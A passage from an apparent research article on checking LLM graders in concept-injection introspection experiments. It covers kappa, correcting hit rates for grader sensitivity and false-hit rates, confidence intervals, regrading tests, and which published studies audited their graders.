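For the hit rate, the only question is whether the answer counts as the target. Grader and raters agree on this in 135 + 49 + 176 = 360 cases, or 90%. Some agreement would occur by chance. The grader chose the target in 40% of cases and the raters in 37.5%, so unrelated choices would both be the target 15% of the time (0.40 × 0.375) and both be something else 37.5% of the time (0.60 × 0.625). Chance agreement is therefore 52.5%, and

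kappa = (0.90 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.79

Many researchers would be satisfied with that. But suppose 100 of the 400 answers came from strong injections:

| | Moderate injection | Strong injection |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 300 | 100 |
| Raters chose the target | 130 | 20 |
| Grader chose the target | 140 | 20 |
| Both chose the target | 125 | 10 |
| Agreement | 93% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.87 | 0.38 |

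Under strong injection, the grader missed half of the answers that were about the target and wrongly credited ten others. The overall kappa doesn't show this because most of the answers were easy to grade. The hit rate doesn't show it either. It is 20% whether the grader or people score the answers, because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

The vision-language study had a similar result with real data. Over 2,469 answers, the embedding rule agreed with the Qwen grader at a kappa of 0.85, but on answers from the steering-only baseline, its kappa against the study's two graders was only between 0.2 and 0.5. These comparisons are between automatic scorers, but high overall agreement in a human audit could also hide poor agreement in one condition.

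Kappa also depends on how often the tested model succeeds. A grader with the same error rates as the one above would have a kappa of only 0.43 on a model that named the concept in 5% of trials. For both reasons, a paper should print the full table for each condition, with kappa as a summary.

### Correcting the hit rate

Let *s* be the share of answers about the target for which the grader picks the target, and *g* the share of all other answers for which it does so. If *t* is the true share of answers about the target, hits come from both groups:

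hit rate = *s* × *t* + *g* × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (hit rate − *g*) / (*s* − *g*)

In the example, *s* is 135/150 = 90% and *g* is 25/250 = 10%. The hit rate of 40% then becomes 37.5%, which is what the raters found. Other error rates would change the result considerably:

| *s* | *g* | True share when the hit rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 37.5% |
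| 75% | 10% | 46% |
| 90% | 20% | 29% |

With *s* at 100% and *g* at 10%, this is the familiar correction for guessing on a ten-option exam. Chance is 10% by design, but *g* can be higher. For example, "warmth" isn't about volcanoes by strict rules, yet the grader may pick "Volcanoes" for it more often than one time in ten. A run with shuffled targets wouldn't show this, because shuffling separates "warmth" from the target it nearly matches. The right *g* therefore has to come from labelled answers from the real trials.

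Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, using the medical terms sensitivity for *s* and specificity for 1 − *g*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in the form used here and notes that it assumes *s* is larger than *g*.

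### The interval

The audit only estimates *s* and *g*, so their uncertainty belongs in the error bars. If the audited answers are separate from the *n* answers behind the hit rate *h*, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *g*)²

Here *m*₁ is the number of audited answers about the target and *m*₀ is the number of other audited answers. The denominator matters most. If *s* is 90% and *g* is 10%, it enlarges every error by a factor of 1.25. If *s* were only 30%, with the same *g*, the factor would be five.

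Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require *s* and *g*. The experimenter takes the grader's hit rate on all answers and adds the raters' hit rate minus the grader's on the audited answers. In the example, that is 40% + (37.5% − 40%) = 37.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a related method that first replaces each verdict with the label a person would be expected to give, then makes a similar adjustment.

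The next table assumes 5,000 graded answers with a hit rate of 40%, and the audit of 400.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hit rate | 40% | ± 1.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 37.5% | ± 4.7 points |
| Correction with *s* and *g* | 37.5% | ± 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 37.5% | ± 3.4 points |

The raw hit rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the correct value. Grading more answers would narrow the interval without correcting the error. Auditing 40 answers instead of 400 would widen the interval for the score corrected with *s* and *g* to about ± 12 points.

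The human labels alone do nearly as well as either correction. If people have already labelled 400 answers from the same mix of settings, 5,000 machine grades add fairly little. The correction is more attractive when the experimenter wants to reuse *s* and *g* for a model or setting with few labels of its own, but that is also where it can go wrong.

### When the correction makes things worse

If the experimenter applies the pooled values, 90% and 10%, to each strength separately, the hit rate under strong injection changes from 20%, which was already correct, to (20 − 10)/80 = 12.5%. Under moderate injection, it changes from 46.7% to 45.8%, while the raters found 43.3%. The true gap between the two conditions is 23 points, compared with 27 in the raw scores and 33 in the corrected scores.

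Using separate error rates corrects the estimate but leaves it imprecise. For strong injection, *s* is 50% and *g* is 12.5%, and the correction gives the right figure, 20%. But that value of *s* comes from only 20 answers, so the interval is about ± 20 points. The experimenter would do better to report the human labels for that condition, which give 20% ± 8 points, or to audit more of its answers.

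The same problem can affect a ranking of models. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one audit for several models by default. It recommends reporting the judge's quality (here *s* − *g*), how much that quality differs between the models being compared, and a confidence interval for the difference. A large difference, or an interval that excludes zero, is a strong warning against a shared audit.

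*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction after using GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 labelled pairs, *s* was 87.1% and *g* was 3.2%. The formula gives a negative share if GPT-5.4 calls fewer than 3.2% of a group of pairs similar, and the study replaced negative shares with zero. To calculate intervals, it resampled whole papers 10,000 times, with new random values of *s* and *g* each time. An injection experiment could resample whole concepts in the same way. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the error rates also applied to such pairs, and it says that this assumption is untested.

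The score can't be corrected if the grader never reports a success. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that look for defects in the work of transaction agents, the judge flagged no defects, so no reweighting could recover the true number. For a judge that does flag some defects, the study gives a hypothetical example in which a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. It calls this only an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because it measured *s* per type of defect, while the formula needs *s* per turn of conversation, like the reported rate. Applying error rates measured on distinct pairs of concept and answer to a hit rate per trial would create the same mismatch.

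Some differences are too large for the grader's errors to explain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Gemma 3 27B's detection rate for injected thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8% after researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with refusals. Missed detections alone could produce this gap only if the grader missed about five in six real detections in the ordinary model and none in the modified one. False hits alone could produce it only if the grader accepted about 59% of the modified model's failures, but it accepted only 7.3% of that model's answers when no thought was injected.

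Papers that report a ten-word score could follow two guides to reporting model-graded results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that a paper should state whether its scores are raw or corrected, how large the audit was, whether one audit served all models, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover.

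### Would the grader give the same score again?

The audit applies only to the model version and prompt it tested. A repeatable grader can still be wrong, but if a grader isn't repeatable, its measured *s* and *g* won't stay accurate for long.

The easiest test is to grade every answer again with exactly the same prompt. If the hit-or-miss verdict changes for 10% of answers, about 20% of all answers may be toss-ups, since a toss-up gets two different verdicts half the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes some of the variation in its scores for individual concepts to random sampling by the tested model and noise in the grader. Regrading the saved answers would separate the two, because only the grader's verdicts could change.

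Next, the experimenter can reword the prompt without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "Here is a word" with "Here is a model's answer". If the hit rate changes by more than it did between identical runs, it depends on the wording. Two prompts in the same study can also set different standards, so an audit of one would not cover the other. Lederman and Mahowald used a lenient prompt for their main grading and a second prompt to find out when in a response the model settled on a concept. In the second, they gave the grader partial responses and told it to mark a concept correct if it was a synonym, in the same category or clearly related.

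If a second grader from another developer scores the same answers, those on which the two disagree are good candidates for the human audit.

The experimenter should also record the grader's exact version, because companies update and eventually retire the models they host. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini, all graders in injection studies, run only on services that their developers control. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used graders with downloadable weights and had them always choose the most probable token, so other researchers can repeat the grading much more closely. With a hosted grader, the experimenter should save every answer, word list, prompt and raw reply so that people can audit the verdicts after the model is retired. A replacement grader would need its own *s* and *g*.

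### Which injection studies checked their graders

Of the five studies below, only the vision-language study reports a human check.

| Study | Grader | Human check reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Sonnet 4 | None |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | GPT-4.1-mini | None |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Claude 3 Haiku | None |
| The attempted replication on Llama 3.1 405B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |
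| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b | One author labelled 307 pairs |

The first three papers print their full grading prompts, so readers can judge the instructions but not how well the grader followed them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* lists as a limitation that the judge may introduce systematic biases into all of the paper's analyses.

How much the missing checks matter depends on the result. The Llama replication found no successes in 400 trials, so the concern is that the grader missed some. With a perfect grader, zero in 400 would put the true rate below about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. If the grader caught only half of the real successes, the limit would be 1.5%. For the true rate to be 20%, like that of Claude Opus 4.1, the grader would have had to miss more than 96% of the successes. The judged responses are public, so anyone can look for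 missed successes.

False hits are the bigger concern for Lederman and Mahowald, because their identification rates are low and their grader was lenient. With *s* at 95% and *g* at only 5%, Qwen's highest rate of 13.9% would fall to about 10%. But *g* can't have been 5% at every layer, because the rate at layer 80 was 1.3%, and a hit rate can't be lower than *g* unless the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Few responses at that layer claimed to detect a thought, so the grader had few chances to accept a wrong answer. A correction for this study would need a separate audit for each group of layers.

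A string search could easily check, for all 87,847 injection trials, their grader's verdicts on whether the target word appeared in the response. If the grader often got this wrong, its verdicts on the harder question of what the model had identified would deserve little trust.

For the ten-word test itself, nobody has published the error rates for fragments and vague answers, where a correction would matter most.

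### The checks in order of cost

Most of the checks can use saved answers, and several need no new grading. The order is approximate because the last check takes much more compute when the tested model is large.

| Check | Extra work | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Save the grader's version, prompts, word lists and raw replies | Storage | Scores that nobody can re-examine once the grader is gone |
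| Count the target's positions and the replies that name no listed word or several | A pass through the logs | A target that is always in the same place; a shifted chance level |
| Find answers that are themselves listed words and see whether the grader chose them | A string search | Mistakes on answers with an obvious right choice |
| Send the grader nonsense answers | Short grader calls | A preference for certain words |
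| Regrade with the same prompt, shuffled lists and new wording | Several grader calls per answer | Verdicts that depend on luck, order or phrasing |
| Score answers against targets from other trials | One grader call per answer | Hits that come from the model's habits or the choice of lists |
| Regrade with another developer's model | One call per answer to a second model | Quirks of one model family |
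| Have two people label a few hundred answers | A few hours of reading | Leniency that graders share; error rates that differ between conditions |
| Run the tested model with no injection and with other concepts | New runs of the tested model | Hits that have nothing to do with the injected concept |
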